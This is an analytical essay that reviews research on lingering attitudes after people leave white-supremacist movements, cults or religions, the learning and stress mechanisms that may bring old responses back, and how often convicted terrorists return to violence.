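Simi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative. In it, 74 of 89 people (83 percent) found it very difficult to leave, but that figure cannot be generalized to all former white supremacists. People who give lectures about their past or are in touch with an organization that helps people leave may have struggled more than those who quietly drifted away. The interviewees were also describing events from memory, sometimes decades later.

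The interviewees may have borrowed the language of addiction, since people often describe bad behaviour in medical terms, which can relieve them of responsibility for it. The researchers raise this possibility themselves but reply that the line between real addiction and talk of addiction is less clear than it seems, because clinicians also diagnose addiction partly by asking people about their urges. That is a fair point about urges, but it doesn't show that hate affects the brain as heroin does. The researchers say they are less concerned with whether the interviewees were really addicted than with the unwanted reactions they described, such as Teddy's goose bumps, which are evidence of residual whatever he calls them.

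Another problem is the lack of a comparison group. Many people who have never joined a racist movement make assumptions like Darren's about other drivers, so his reaction may be ordinary prejudice. Bonnie's salute and Jackson's talk of bloodlines are much more specific to the movement. Anger can also have older causes. The 47 people DeMichele and colleagues interviewed described childhood abuse and neglect in detail, and this mistreatment may have left some of them quick to anger before they joined any group.

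*Addicted to Hate* concludes that the transformation of former members is never complete. In *White supremacy can be addictive* (2017), a summary for a London School of Economics blog, the same researchers write that it is "rarely complete" and that hate does not inevitably persist. The weaker claim fits their evidence better, because fifteen people said leaving was not that hard, and Carter said that after nine years he had got rid of it all.

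### Role residual in ordinary life

The idea of *role residual* comes from research on much less extreme changes than leaving an extremist group or cult. Helen Rose Ebaugh was a nun before she became a sociologist, wife and mother. For *Becoming an Ex*, she interviewed people including retirees, divorced people and former police officers. She used *role residual* to mean the identification that people keep with a role after leaving it, so that they still experience some aspects of it. A retired teacher, for example, may still want to quieten noisy children on a bus.

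Damman applied the idea of role residuals to retirement, developing a measure of them in *Postretirement work role residuals* with data on 860 older people in the Netherlands. Retired people may be happy to go on feeling like engineers or nurses, so the term is broader than "residual" as used here, which means something the person has rejected and does not want.

Former gang members often keep social and emotional ties to their old gang, which can leave them unsure of their role, according to *I Still Love My Hood*, a study of role residual after gang membership. The study also distinguishes passive from strategic residual, which suggests that former members may sometimes find a use for their old identity.

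People retain more of some roles than of others after leaving them. In *The Role and the Person* (1978), the sociologist Ralph Turner argued that a role can merge with the person who holds it. The signs are that the person can't confine the role to the situations it belongs to, resists giving it up even for something better, and takes on the attitudes that go with it. Doug's skinhead, whose whole life follows the ideology, fits this description well.

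Research on people who have left a religion includes a comparison group, which the interviews with white supremacists lacked. *Religious residue*, by Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, used nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong to compare people who were currently religious, formerly religious and never religious. They found that parts of religious psychology and behaviour persist after people stop identifying as religious. According to the Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, about a fifth of 8,264 participants had left a religion, and Van Tongeren says they differ in important ways from other non-religious people.

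This is good evidence that a former identity can leave traces in ordinary people who did not volunteer to talk about their struggles. But people may keep some of these traces by choice. Someone who no longer believes in God may still give to charity because they think it is right. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady et al., 2024) examines negative religious beliefs that linger after people leave religion, which earlier research had largely neglected.

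People who leave a cult may also keep its beliefs on purpose, rather than as a residual of membership. The Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult* gives the example of the Free Zone, whose members practise the techniques of Scientology's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, outside the Church of Scientology. They have left the organization but still hold its worldview.

### Floating after leaving a cult

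Therapists who treat former cult members describe something similar to the momentary flashes of former white supremacists. They call it *floating*, a brief and unintended return to the state of mind the person had in the group. Singer and Lalich report in *Cults in our Midst* that it can come with nostalgia for the group or a fear that one ought to go back. Most people who experience it describe being suspended between their present life and their old one.

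The psychologist Margaret Singer and her co-author Janja Lalich explain floating as a form of dissociation, in which a person stops paying attention to their surroundings. Some groups have members meditate, chant or do similar exercises for hours a day, which gives them years of practice at entering such states. After they leave, a cue that makes them briefly anxious can set off the same response, which lasts longer and is more disruptive than the daydreaming everyone does occasionally.

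The cue can be quite specific. *Pseudo-Identity and the Treatment of Personality Change*, a clinical paper, lists words, tastes, smells and sights, such as a book by the group's leader. It recommends identifying the trigger and, if it is a word that the group gave a special meaning, showing the person the dictionary definition. Singer and Lalich say that floating is more frequent when people are tired or ill, on long drives, during repetitive work, or when they have to decide what to do next. They trace the difficulty with decisions to life in the group, where a wrong one could get a member into trouble.

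One former member asked Singer whether she could see the Devil sitting across the room. She said no and asked when he had first had the idea. His leader used to say "I see the Devil beside you" about anyone he considered untrustworthy. Singer concluded that the man had learned to connect distrust with the Devil and did not yet trust her. A therapist who took his question literally might have mistaken it for a sign of hallucination and diagnosed a psychosis.

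Singer and Lalich estimate that most people need six to 24 months to get their lives working again, though some need only a few months and a few never manage it. Many are still sorting out inner conflicts after two years. Lalich still included floating in *Post cult adjustment*, a list of common problems she gave to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in 2025. The list also includes continuing to judge oneself and others by the group's standards, which is closer than floating to the residual that Simi and colleagues describe.

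All of this evidence comes from clinical experience. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical update cults* notes that therapists are likely to see the former members who were harmed. Langone, who has a clinical background, agrees in *Research on Destructive Cults* that clinical samples overrepresent distressed people. Clinical cases can therefore show that floating happens, but not how common it is among everyone who leaves.

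### The dispute over brainwashing

Many sociologists of religion doubt much of what therapists say about cults. The argument began with the idea of brainwashing, which Singer's *The process of brainwashing* traces to a 1951 book by the journalist Edward Hunter about political indoctrination in China. After the Korean War, in which North Korea tried to convert prisoners of war, Singer and others applied similar ideas to new religious movements in the United States. The public largely accepted these ideas. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* cites a survey of 1,000 New York residents in which 43 percent agreed that someone would have to be brainwashed to leave an organized religion for a cult.

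The sociologists' best evidence is that few people join and stay. Eileen Barker studied recruitment to the Unification Church, whose members are often called Moonies, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of extracts from this literature, summarises her figures twice. In one summary, fewer than 25 percent of people who attended a two-day retreat joined for more than a week, and 5 percent were full-time members a year later. In the other, 8 percent of the 1,000 people who attended an overnight programme in 1979 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members two years later. Barker found no evidence that the church had kidnapped or confined recruits, and people were free to leave.

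Richardson also objected that Singer applied research on prisoners held by force to groups that did not use force. Even with force, the Chinese and Korean programmes had changed few prisoners' basic views. He added that she earned a considerable part of her income from court cases about cults. The British research centre CREST now describes "brainwashing" as a widely discredited term and says that most groups have a high turnover of members.

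These figures are a strong argument against the idea that cults can convert almost anyone, but they are weaker evidence about people who did join. By the first summary of Barker's figures, at least a fifth of those who stayed for more than a week were full-time members a year later, and by the second, up to half were still members after two years. Someone who goes home after a weekend has little to unlearn, whereas Simi's interviewees had spent at least three years in the movement. Floating also doesn't require brainwashing. Singer and Lalich themselves explain it as a habit formed by repeating an exercise, which can happen to someone who joined freely and could have left at any time.

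The sociologists' work on former members' accounts challenges the clinical reports more directly. In the 1970s and 1980s, some parents paid people to seize their adult children and argue with them for days until they renounced the group, a practice called deprogramming. Langone's *Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement* describes an early survey of former members, drawn from a network critical of cults, in which 70 percent had been deprogrammed and 76 percent came from five groups. Symptoms in such a sample could come from the group, the deprogramming or both.

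Lewis found in *Member versus Ex-member Profiles* that former members with more exposure to anti-cult groups had much more negative attitudes towards their old religion. In an earlier article, published in 1987, he and David Bromley questioned whether the cult really caused the "cult withdrawal syndrome". Anti-cult groups may teach people to see an ordinary lapse of attention as "floating", much as talk of addiction may shape how former white supremacists describe their urges. But people who are already distressed are also more likely to look for such groups, so a correlation can't show whether the distress or the contact with the group came first.

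CREST says that people who leave a group on bad terms tend to view it more negatively, and that those around them can reinforce this view. This affects how former members explain their experiences more than whether they accurately report having had them. For example, a former member may be right that a certain chant still makes her lose track of a conversation, even if she is wrong that a leader controlled her mind.

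### People who joined and people raised inside

Singer and Lalich compare former cult members to immigrants, but note that most are returning to a society they once belonged to. Former members have to reconcile the values they held before joining, the group's values and those of the society around them. Lalich likewise writes, in a list of problems, that former members need to "reactivate" their own beliefs and moral code. Such advice assumes they have an earlier self to return to.

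People born into a group have no earlier identity to recover when they leave. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) concludes that they have to build one, often for the first time as adults. The parliamentary committee avoids the word "cult" because the term has no agreed definition and draws attention to a group's beliefs instead of its actions.

Before the final report, the committee published *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups* (2025), which summarizes 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire. About 22 percent of respondents said that they, or the person they were writing about, had been born into the group. The true share may be higher, because the questionnaire did not offer this as an answer and the committee counted it from what people wrote under "other". The committee found that indoctrination was often deeper for those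 born into a group. One respondent said that growing up in a group had wired their brain for black-and-white thinking, and that after 13 years without choices they had to learn what to love and hate.

The respondents chose to take part in an inquiry into harm, so their answers cannot show how most people raised in such groups fare. Still, whether someone joined a group or was raised in it matters for understanding what they retain. Carter, who learned to hate in less than two years, could not shake off the group's reading of the Bible for years, but he did come to see it as a bad one. Someone who has known only one reading since early childhood may not recognize it as the group's, and self-talk like Darren's depends on noticing that a thought belongs to a former self.

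People raised in these groups also need different practical help, because many leave without qualifications, basic life skills or the social experience that others gain as teenagers. In Victoria, those who leave between 18 and 25 are too old for child protection services, and the committee found that adult services were not designed for them.

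## Why stress and old cues bring back abandoned responses

Former members of extremist groups and cults report that old reactions return when they hear a certain song, lose their temper or get tired. Interviews can't show what causes this, because too much else is going on in a person's life. Psychologists have studied the return of abandoned responses in experiments with laboratory animals, students and people who have recovered from depression. None of these experiments involved former extremists, so applying the results to people like Teddy or Bonnie is an inference.

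### Extinction as new learning

A rat that repeatedly hears a tone followed by a mild shock learns to freeze at the sound. If it then keeps hearing the tone without the shock, it gradually stops freezing, a process psychologists call *extinction*.

The obvious explanation is that the rat unlearns the link between tone and shock. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of learning, implies exactly that. In its simplest form, the strength of the link, V, changes on each trial by

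ΔV = α(λ − V)

where α is the speed of learning, and λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. Once the shocks stop, every trial removes the same fraction of what is left. If α is 0.2, only about 1 percent of the link remains after 20 trials, and the rat should soon be no different from one that never had a shock. But according to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this is wrong, because the response can return without any new pairing of tone and shock.

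*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews several ways an abandoned response can return. One is *renewal*, in which the response returns when the setting changes. In one experiment, rats received eight pairings of a signal with a shock, then 84 presentations of the signal alone in a different setting. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of these presentations, but the fear came back when they returned to the original setting. Renewal also occurs, though more weakly, in a third setting where the rats have never had a shock.

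In *spontaneous recovery*, the response returns with time alone. If the experimenter waits before playing the tone again, the first response can be as strong as it was at the end of the original training. In *reinstatement*, the rat fears the tone again after a few shocks without it, usually only in the place where it received those shocks.

Bouton concludes that extinction is a second piece of learning, which the animal stores alongside the first. In the terms used for retraining, this makes extinction an overlay. The tone now has two meanings, and the situation determines which one the animal retrieves, much as a shout of "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The first meaning an animal learns carries over well to new places and times, while the second works more like an exception that applies only where the animal learned it.

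Learning a new response to the same signal doesn't remove the old one either. Researchers taught rats to fear a tone by following it with shocks, then began following it with food instead. The rats stopped fearing the tone and came to expect food, but the fear had returned when the researchers tested them 28 days later.

The effect also occurs in people. Mystkowski and colleagues gave students who feared spiders one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. When the students met the spider a week later in the other place, about 30 percent of the distress that the session had removed came back, compared with 7.5 percent in the same place. Collins and Brandon had social drinkers look at and smell beer seven to ten times in one room, until they salivated less and felt less urge to drink. In a different room, between 69 and 92 percent of the lost reaction returned.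 Less of it returned if the drinkers filled in their ratings with the same distinctive pencil and clipboard as before, which presumably reminded them of the earlier sessions.

Renewal is a robust finding. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* cites studies that found it in humans, rodents and pigeons, with both unpleasant and rewarding events. Evidence on relearning is less consistent. Rabbits relearn an extinguished eye-blink faster than untrained rabbits learn it, as expected if the old association survives. But after many extinction trials, animals can relearn a fear more slowly than they first learned it. Other tests show that the old association can still be intact in these cases, so slow relearning is poor evidence that it has gone.

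Bouton counts moods, hormones, drugs and recent events as contexts, along with places. If so, a former skinhead who has learned to be relaxed around strangers while sober and in a good mood may be less relaxed when drunk or angry. Bouton recommends treating people in the situations where their problem occurs, spacing out the sessions and giving them reminders. Treatment in several places reduces renewal in rats, but it works less well if the original learning also happened in several places. It may therefore work less well for someone like Doug, who was a skinhead in every part of his life.

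### Habits under stress

Extinction explains why a cue can bring back an old response, but not why stress would. Stress may do so by making people act more from habit. A goal-directed action depends on whether the person currently wants its result, while a habit is a direct reaction to a situation. For example, someone may open the fridge out of habit on entering the kitchen, even after a large meal.

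In 2009 Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf tested whether stress makes people keep choosing a reward out of habit after they have stopped wanting it. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) describes their procedure and reports a replication. The stressed group first held a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes while an experimenter watched, criticized and filmed them. All participants then learned which symbols on a screen were most likely to bring a sip of chocolate milk or orange juice. Next they ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, and chose between the symbols again without receiving either drink. In the original study, unstressed participants became less likely to choose the symbol for the drink that matched the food they had eaten, but stressed participants kept choosing it.

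In this experiment the stress came before the learning, so it is a poor match for the situation of a former member, who learned the old response years before the stress. In a 2010 follow-up that is a closer match, Schwabe and Wolf applied the stress after the learning and the meal, and again found more habitual choices.

Smeets and colleagues repeated both experiments with Schwabe's help, using larger samples than the originals (80 and 95 participants). Stress didn't shift participants towards habit in either replication. But the unstressed participants didn't clearly favour the food they still wanted, so there was little goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. In the first replication, eating one food had made both drinks less appealing. These results weaken some of the support for the claim but don't show that it is false.

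Other studies have found the effect, sometimes only in people with poor working memory or a strong hormonal reaction to stress. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports an experiment with 58 people in which stressed participants were less sensitive to a reward losing its value. But a positive result can be misleading. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that researchers often mistake goal-directed actions for habits, because a participant who is full may still have reasons to earn food, such as saving it for later.

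*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* offers a rival explanation of why people return to old behaviour under stress. It argues that drug users value the drug more when they feel bad, and so choose to seek it for relief. Animals that have stopped pressing a lever for a drug typically start again after stress, and people put into a bad mood typically want their drug more.

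Each explanation could be true of some former extremists. Bonnie's salute in the restaurant looks like a habit, since it got her nothing she wanted. A lonely former member who phones an old comrade is pursuing a goal, and finding other company would probably help him more than practising self-control.

### Old attitudes in a sad mood

Research on depression tells us more about beliefs than studies of lever presses or drink choices do, because depressed people often hold attitudes such as "I'm worthless" that they no longer express after they recover. Psychologists call the return of such attitudes in a low mood *cognitive reactivity*.

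In *Cognitive Reactivity to Sad Mood Provocation and the Prediction of Depressive Relapse* (2006), Segal, Kennedy and colleagues randomly assigned 301 depressed outpatients in Toronto to antidepressants or cognitive behaviour therapy. Ninety-nine who recovered rated their agreement with a list of dysfunctional attitudes, spent ten minutes recalling a sad time while listening to a piece by Prokofiev at half speed, and then filled in an equivalent list. The researchers followed them for 18 months.

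Of the patients whose score rose by at least eight points, 69 percent relapsed, compared with 30 percent of those whose score changed little and 32 percent of those whose score fell by at least eight. Patients who later relapsed had not become significantly sadder during the music than the others, so the two groups seemed to differ in how sadness affected their thinking.

The eight-point cut-off makes the result look stronger than it is, because the researchers derived it from the difference between relapsers and non-relapsers in the same data. Another of their analyses avoided this problem by using the full range of scores. In that analysis, a rise of 16 points increased the risk of relapse by 42 percent, after allowing for the type of treatment and the number of earlier episodes.

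Later studies disagree about whether cognitive reactivity predicts relapse. Figueroa and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive reactivity versus dysfunctional cognitions*, acknowledge failed replications. But their own study, which used a questionnaire instead of sad music, found that cognitive reactivity did predict relapse, as Raes (2015) notes in *Reactivity at Different Levels of Cognitive Analysis*. Van Rijsbergen, Bockting and Burger (2013), in *Mood Reactivity Rather than Cognitive Reactivity Is Predictive of Depressive Relapse*, studied 187 recovered patients over five and a half years and found almost the reverse of Segal's result. How much a patient's mood changed predicted relapse, but how much their attitudes changed did not.

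The largest of these studies is *Cognitive reactivity compared to other risk factors* (Solis, Carlier and colleagues, 2025), which followed 1,734 people in the Netherlands for up to nine years. Among the 843 who had been depressed before, cognitive reactivity did not predict relapse once the researchers allowed for factors such as remaining symptoms and neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotions. It did predict a first episode among the 891 who had never been depressed. This fits poorly with the idea that an earlier depression leaves behind attitudes that sadness can reactivate, although those attitudes could date from childhood.

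There is better evidence that sadness briefly brings back old ways of thinking. Segal and colleagues cite an experiment in which formerly depressed people paid more attention to depressive words when they were mildly sad, but not when they were in a normal mood. People who had never been depressed showed no such change. Similarly, evidence that a former extremist's old responses have been reactivated does not show that the person has reengaged with extremism.

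Segal and colleagues offer two explanations for the returning attitudes. They may lie inactive until sadness activates them. Or they may always be active, but the person suppresses them until sadness uses up the mental effort this requires. The difference matters for people who rely on self-talk, such as Darren, the truck driver. If he is suppressing old thoughts, anything that occupies his mind could let them return, even when he is happy.

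### Can an old response be rewritten?

Some researchers think it is possible to change the original memory. They think recalling a memory can make it unstable for a while, so that the brain has to store it again, a process they call *reconsolidation*. Interfering at that point might weaken the memory permanently.

In 2009 Merel Kindt and colleagues taught volunteers to fear a picture by following it with electric shocks. The next day they gave some of them propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, and then briefly reminded them of the picture. A day later, the picture no longer made these volunteers startle, and new shocks did not bring the reaction back, but they still expected a shock after the picture. This is the reverse of what happens to people like Jackson, who still respond automatically after giving up the belief.

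Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results, and Kindt's own group has published failures. Other researchers have tried a drug-free version, reminding people of the fear shortly before extinction. *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* tested this on 40 people who had learned to fear a virtual environment. The next day, fear had recovered equally in those who had received the reminder and those who had not.

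The results in mice are more encouraging. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports an experiment on a month-old fear. Two hours before the reminder and extinction, the mice explored an unfamiliar open space for five minutes. They later showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. This is good evidence of a lasting change, but the group had only nine mice, and they feared a single sound. A white supremacist's associations come from years of practice with many cues, and nobody knows whether a reminder could make all of them unstable at once.

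### Stress after leaving an extremist group

If stress can bring back old responses, the period after leaving a group should be risky. Meredith and Horgan (2024), in *After They Leave*, interviewed ten former violent extremists and six practitioners who help people leave. At least six of the ten had belonged to far-right groups and one to a jihadist group. The researchers identified 97 kinds of stress and sorted them into 12 categories and four dimensions.

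| Dimension of distress | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life and social | Money, work, housing, relationships, social skills | Timothy had no retirement savings because his group expected a race war any day |
| Psychological and physical well-being | Mental health, physical health, emotions | Doug, a former militia member, had nightmares about killing people |
| Safety and consequences | Threats, legal trouble, public exposure | A man Danielle had refused to date looked into her past and got her fired from two jobs |
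| Transition and identity | The pace of change, identity, worldview | Simon had been a soldier and then a Klan leader, and did not know who he was without such a role |

The first one to two years after leaving were usually the worst. People had to find housing and work while they dealt with loneliness, anger and fear of their old group. Simon called the first six months "hell". Danielle had feared for her life, but she said loneliness was the hardest part. Later, as their lives settled, people turned to questions about their past and identity.

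Several interviewees also described old reactions that persisted after people left. Felix said his brain was "fixed on mistrust" and that he had to consciously choose to act against it. A practitioner said that some people still automatically sorted others into allies and threats more than 20 years after leaving. Doug (not the skinhead of the same name in Simi's study) got disproportionately angry over small things, and he relies on his wife to tell him when he falls back into old patterns. Her comments may work as reminders, like the pencil and clipboard in the beer experiment.

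These interviews can't establish that stress caused the old reactions. The old reactions may instead have caused stress, since someone who distrusts everyone will find it hard to make friends and may become lonely. Some of the 97 stressors, including distrust and anger, are possible residuals. Some are also common among people who have never been extremists, and the study had no comparison group. Only one of the ten had left less than a year earlier, so most of what they said about the first two years came from memory.

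Recruitment was also difficult. After a participant posted the invitation on social media, nearly 150 people signed up within three days, and the researchers suspected that not all were former extremists. They added a screening conversation, which led to three of the ten interviews. Meredith and Horgan plan a larger survey with control and comparison groups, which could show which stresses are specific to former extremists, but researchers would need an experiment to find out whether stress brings back old reactions.

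### How to test the mechanisms on former extremists

Such an experiment could adapt Segal's procedure. Researchers would recruit former members of one movement and a comparison group of similar people who had never joined it. Participants would rate how much they agree with statements from the movement's ideology and complete a rapid sorting task that measures automatic associations. They would repeat both after one of five short activities, assigned at random: listening to sad music, holding a hand in ice water, listening to the movement's music, memorizing long numbers, or doing a neutral activity.

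The explanations predict different results. If old cues retrieve old learning, the movement's music should strengthen automatic associations even in former members who are calm. If stress produces habitual reactions, the ice water should also strengthen those associations but leave considered opinions unchanged. If former extremists have something like cognitive reactivity, sad music should make them agree more with the old statements. If memorizing numbers also increases agreement, without making anyone sad, the former members were probably already suppressing those beliefs. The comparison group would show how much of each change was ordinary prejudice or irritation.

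The researchers would then follow the former members for at least two years, using cut-offs fixed in advance. Segal and colleagues analysed about 40 relapses among 99 patients. If reengagement were much rarer than that, the study would need far more people than the 89 Simi and colleagues managed to find, so short relapses like Bonnie's would be a more practical outcome to measure.

The experiment could also harm participants, if Melanie was right about how the old music would affect her. Sessions would have to be brief, with a therapist available afterwards. It might be safest to leave out people who had just left their group, although they are under the most stress.

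## How often people return to violence and whether belief predicts it

A former neo-Nazi who shouts an old slogan in a restaurant has not gone back to the movement. Researchers mostly use court records to estimate how many people do go back, and these show few people convicted of terrorism a second time. Former terrorists' autobiographies suggest a much higher rate of return, and are one of the few sources of evidence on whether people who still believe in the cause are more likely to go back.

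### Reconvictions in Belgium

*Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) used Belgium's central criminal record to follow 407 people convicted of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. By November 2024, ten of them (2.5 percent) had a new conviction for terrorism, and 76 (18.7 percent) had a new conviction of any kind. About half of the first new offences were traffic violations serious enough to go to court.

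An earlier study of the same records, which ended in 2020, found rates of 1.1 percent for terrorism and 9.9 percent for any offence. The rates rose partly because four more years had passed. The new study also left out 208 people whom courts had convicted in their absence. Only 2.4 percent of them had a new conviction of any kind, but this does not show that they had reformed, because some may have died or emigrated without the Belgian authorities knowing, and anyone still fighting abroad would probably not appear in the records.

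Someone convicted in 2008 had 16 years in which to reoffend, while someone convicted in 2023 had about one. A simple percentage treats the two alike. *Survival analysis*, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, takes the difference into account. It divides time into short periods and asks, for each one, what share of the people still under observation reoffended. The probability of reaching time t without a new offence is then

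S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … 

where n is the number of people at the start of a period who have not reoffended and whom the researchers can still follow, and d is the number of them who reoffend during it.

Suppose researchers follow 100 people and ten reoffend in the first year. Records for another 30 end after that year. Six of the remaining 60 reoffend in the second year. Dividing the 16 who reoffended by the original 100 gives a rate of 16 percent. Survival analysis instead multiplies the share who did not reoffend in each year, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a two-year risk of 19 percent.

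For the Belgian group, the estimated risk of a new offence within five years was slightly over 20 percent. People who had gone five years without a new offence were unlikely to commit one later. These figures cover offences of any kind, because ten terrorism cases were too few to analyse separately, so they can't show whether the risk of terrorism falls after five years.

The follow-up period also starts at conviction, not at release. The typical Belgian prison sentence for terrorism is about five years, so many people with long sentences had little chance to reoffend when the risk seemed highest. Most of the early reoffenders had probably received short or suspended sentences, or none. New offences also take time to appear in the records, with an average of 1.6 years between offence and conviction. Vande Velde and Mine therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

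The number of earlier convictions was the strongest predictor of a new offence. Leaders of terrorist groups had about a quarter of the risk of people who had only provided material help, but 69 percent of the leaders had received sentences of more than five years, so they probably had less opportunity to reoffend. Criminal records don't cover belief or contact with other extremists, so they can't show whether the ten people with new terrorism convictions still believed in their cause, or how many of the other 397 did.

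### Rates in other countries

Most studies find that between 1 and 5 percent of people convicted of terrorism are later convicted of it again, according to Vande Velde and Mine. Silke and Morrison (2020), in *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners*, collected all the figures in this table except the newest Belgian one.

| Place and period | People followed | What counted as a return | Share |
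|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2006–2024 | 407 people convicted of terrorism | New terrorism conviction | 2.5% |
| Belgium, 1990–2019 | 557 jihadist offenders | Repeat terrorist offence | 2.3% |
| Belgium, 1990–2019 | The same 557 | As above, or suspected return to terrorism | 4.8% |
| England and Wales, 2013–2019 | 196 released terrorist prisoners | New terrorism conviction | 3% |
| Netherlands, 2012–2018 | 189 people under a specialist probation team | New terrorist offence | 4.2% |
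| Northern Ireland, 1998–2011 | 453 released paramilitary prisoners | Recall to prison over alleged terrorism | 2.2% |
| Guantanamo Bay, 2002–2017 | 714 released detainees | Return confirmed by US intelligence | 16.9% |
| Israel, 2004–2017 | 1,517 "security prisoners" | Return to prison within five years | 60.2% |

The two highest rates measure something different from the others. US intelligence counted Guantanamo detainees as having returned to violence without requiring a conviction. It listed another 12.2 percent as suspected, sometimes based on a single source. A separate review in 2014 used stricter criteria and found that at most 8.4 percent had returned, including suspected cases. The Israeli prisoners had served an average of 32 weeks, and some had spent less than a week in prison or had never been convicted. Silke and Morrison suspect that many were rioters or street protesters.

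American figures can make a return to terrorism look more common than it is, because they count offences of any kind. In *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (2019), Omi Hodwitz found that four of 247 people released after terrorism convictions had reoffended, or 1.6 percent. Hodwitz (2021), an update with the same title, counted 11 of 354, or 3.1 percent. Their offences included forgery, misuse of food stamps, domestic violence and driving without a licence. Only one case had even a possible link to terrorism. It involved a man who had smuggled people for profit, including members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and had gone back to smuggling.

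Part of the increase from four to 11 came from better records. For example, one offender had stolen groceries years earlier, but her local authority had only recently begun to put its cases online.

A fair test of the common claim that terrorist offenders reoffend far less than other criminals must count the same offences for both groups. Terrorist recidivism figures count only terrorist offences, which are rare, while ordinary recidivism figures include crimes such as theft and assault. The Dutch study allows a fairer comparison because it counts new offences of any kind. Of the 189 people the specialist team supervised, 5.8 percent reoffended, against 45 to 56 percent of other people on probation.

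### Undetected activity, surveillance and time at risk

Court records measure recidivism and can miss reengagement. Usman Khan spent eight years in prison for planning terrorist attacks and was released in December 2018. Less than a year later he killed two people near London Bridge, and police shot him dead. No court could convict him again, so the British figure of 3 percent leaves him out; including him raises it to 3.6 percent. The figure would also miss a released prisoner who recruited others without being caught.

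Surveillance can lower the recorded rate of return to violence by deterring some people, and raise it by catching more of those who do return. In Britain, police, prisons and probation officers jointly manage released terrorist prisoners, who may have to wear a tag, obey a curfew and stay off the internet. Hodwitz argues that close supervision makes hidden reoffending unlikely, since American officers noticed people driving without a licence or using a forbidden computer. But a private conversation with an old comrade is much harder to notice, and supervision often ends after some years.

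Silke and Morrison think supervision explains only part of the low rate. Under the same British arrangements, 13 percent of serious sex offenders reoffended within a year. The 3 percent for terrorist prisoners counts only new terrorism convictions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Silke and Morrison suggest that political motives also matter, because someone who uses violence to reach a political goal has no reason to take up ordinary crime after prison, and may have no reason to resume the violence if the political situation has changed.

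In Northern Ireland, the prisoners were released under a peace agreement. Sri Lanka's government released about 11,000 captured members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, after the army had completely defeated the group, and soldiers remained in the areas it had held. Silke and Morrison estimate that less than 1 percent of those released reoffended. This low rate is weak evidence about what the former prisoners believed, because even a convinced separatist had no army left to rejoin.

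Time in prison also makes rates look lower. A man who received a seven-year sentence in 2019 might have spent the next five years in prison, yet the Belgian study would count him as having gone five years without reoffending. To estimate the risk properly, researchers would need to start counting at release and allow for deportation and death. The older Belgian research in the table did look at release dates, and found that most of those who returned did so within nine months. Former extremists describe this period as the most stressful, but it is also when their ties to old contacts are freshest.

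### Higher rates in autobiographies

Autobiographies can describe activity that never came before a court. In *Returning to the Fight*, a study that predates Altier's 2021 article of the same name, Altier, Boyle and Horgan reused the 87 autobiographies and 185 periods of involvement from *Why They Leave*. They found rates of return close to those for ordinary crime, except when a whole group had chosen to disarm.

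Altier and Boyle (2019) report in *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release* that people returned to terrorism after 64 percent of the 82 periods of involvement that ended in prison. Of those who had left voluntarily, 58 percent returned, as did about two-thirds of the 12 whose group had been defeated. Most of these people had no exit programme or parole officer, which may be one reason they returned more often than prisoners do today.

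In *On Recidivism*, Sageman (2021) rejects the study's overall recidivism rate, which he gives as 64.6 percent. He argues that the sample is unrepresentative, that the study confuses a base rate with the percentage of recidivists in a sample, and that it relies on the questionable idea of a single global population of terrorists.

The sampling objection is persuasive. Someone who spent six months in a group and then left for an ordinary job is less likely to write a book about it than a leader who fought, went to prison and fought again. Counting departures instead of people can raise the rate further. Suppose that nine people leave once and stay out, while a tenth leaves five times and goes back after the first four. One person in ten has returned, but four of the 14 departures, or 29 percent, ended in a return.

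Altier, Boyle and Horgan replied in *On Re-engagement and Risk Factors* (2021), which Vande Velde and Mine cite among the few works to warn that official rates may be too low. Both sides can be right, since court records miss people who return undetected and autobiographies leave out most people who left once and kept quiet. But the gap between 3 percent and 64 percent is too wide to estimate the true rate by averaging the two figures. For prisoners released in western Europe today, the court figures are the better guide because they at least describe that group.

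### Whether people who still believe are more likely to return

Altier, Boyle and Horgan found that people were more likely to return if they still held radical beliefs or kept up ties with associates involved in terrorism. The probability of returning was highest in a person's mid- to late twenties and fell below 20 percent by age 45. Marriage, children and work did not generally make people less likely to return in the short term, once the researchers accounted for beliefs and ties.

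Belief may also affect how people respond to other influences. Altier and Boyle report that terrorists who were not strongly committed to the ideology were more open to leaving for a family, a job or money. A programme that offers job training might therefore work well for someone who joined for the excitement but do little for a committed believer.

Sageman's criticism of the sample weakens these findings less than it weakens the overall rate. Even if memoir writers return to violence unusually often, those who still believe may return more often than those who don't, and the same may be true of other former terrorists. But the choice of sample could distort this comparison too. If believers who quietly stayed out seldom write books, the sample will overstate the link between belief and return. Memory could have the same effect, since an author who knows he went back may describe his belief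 during the break as stronger than it was.

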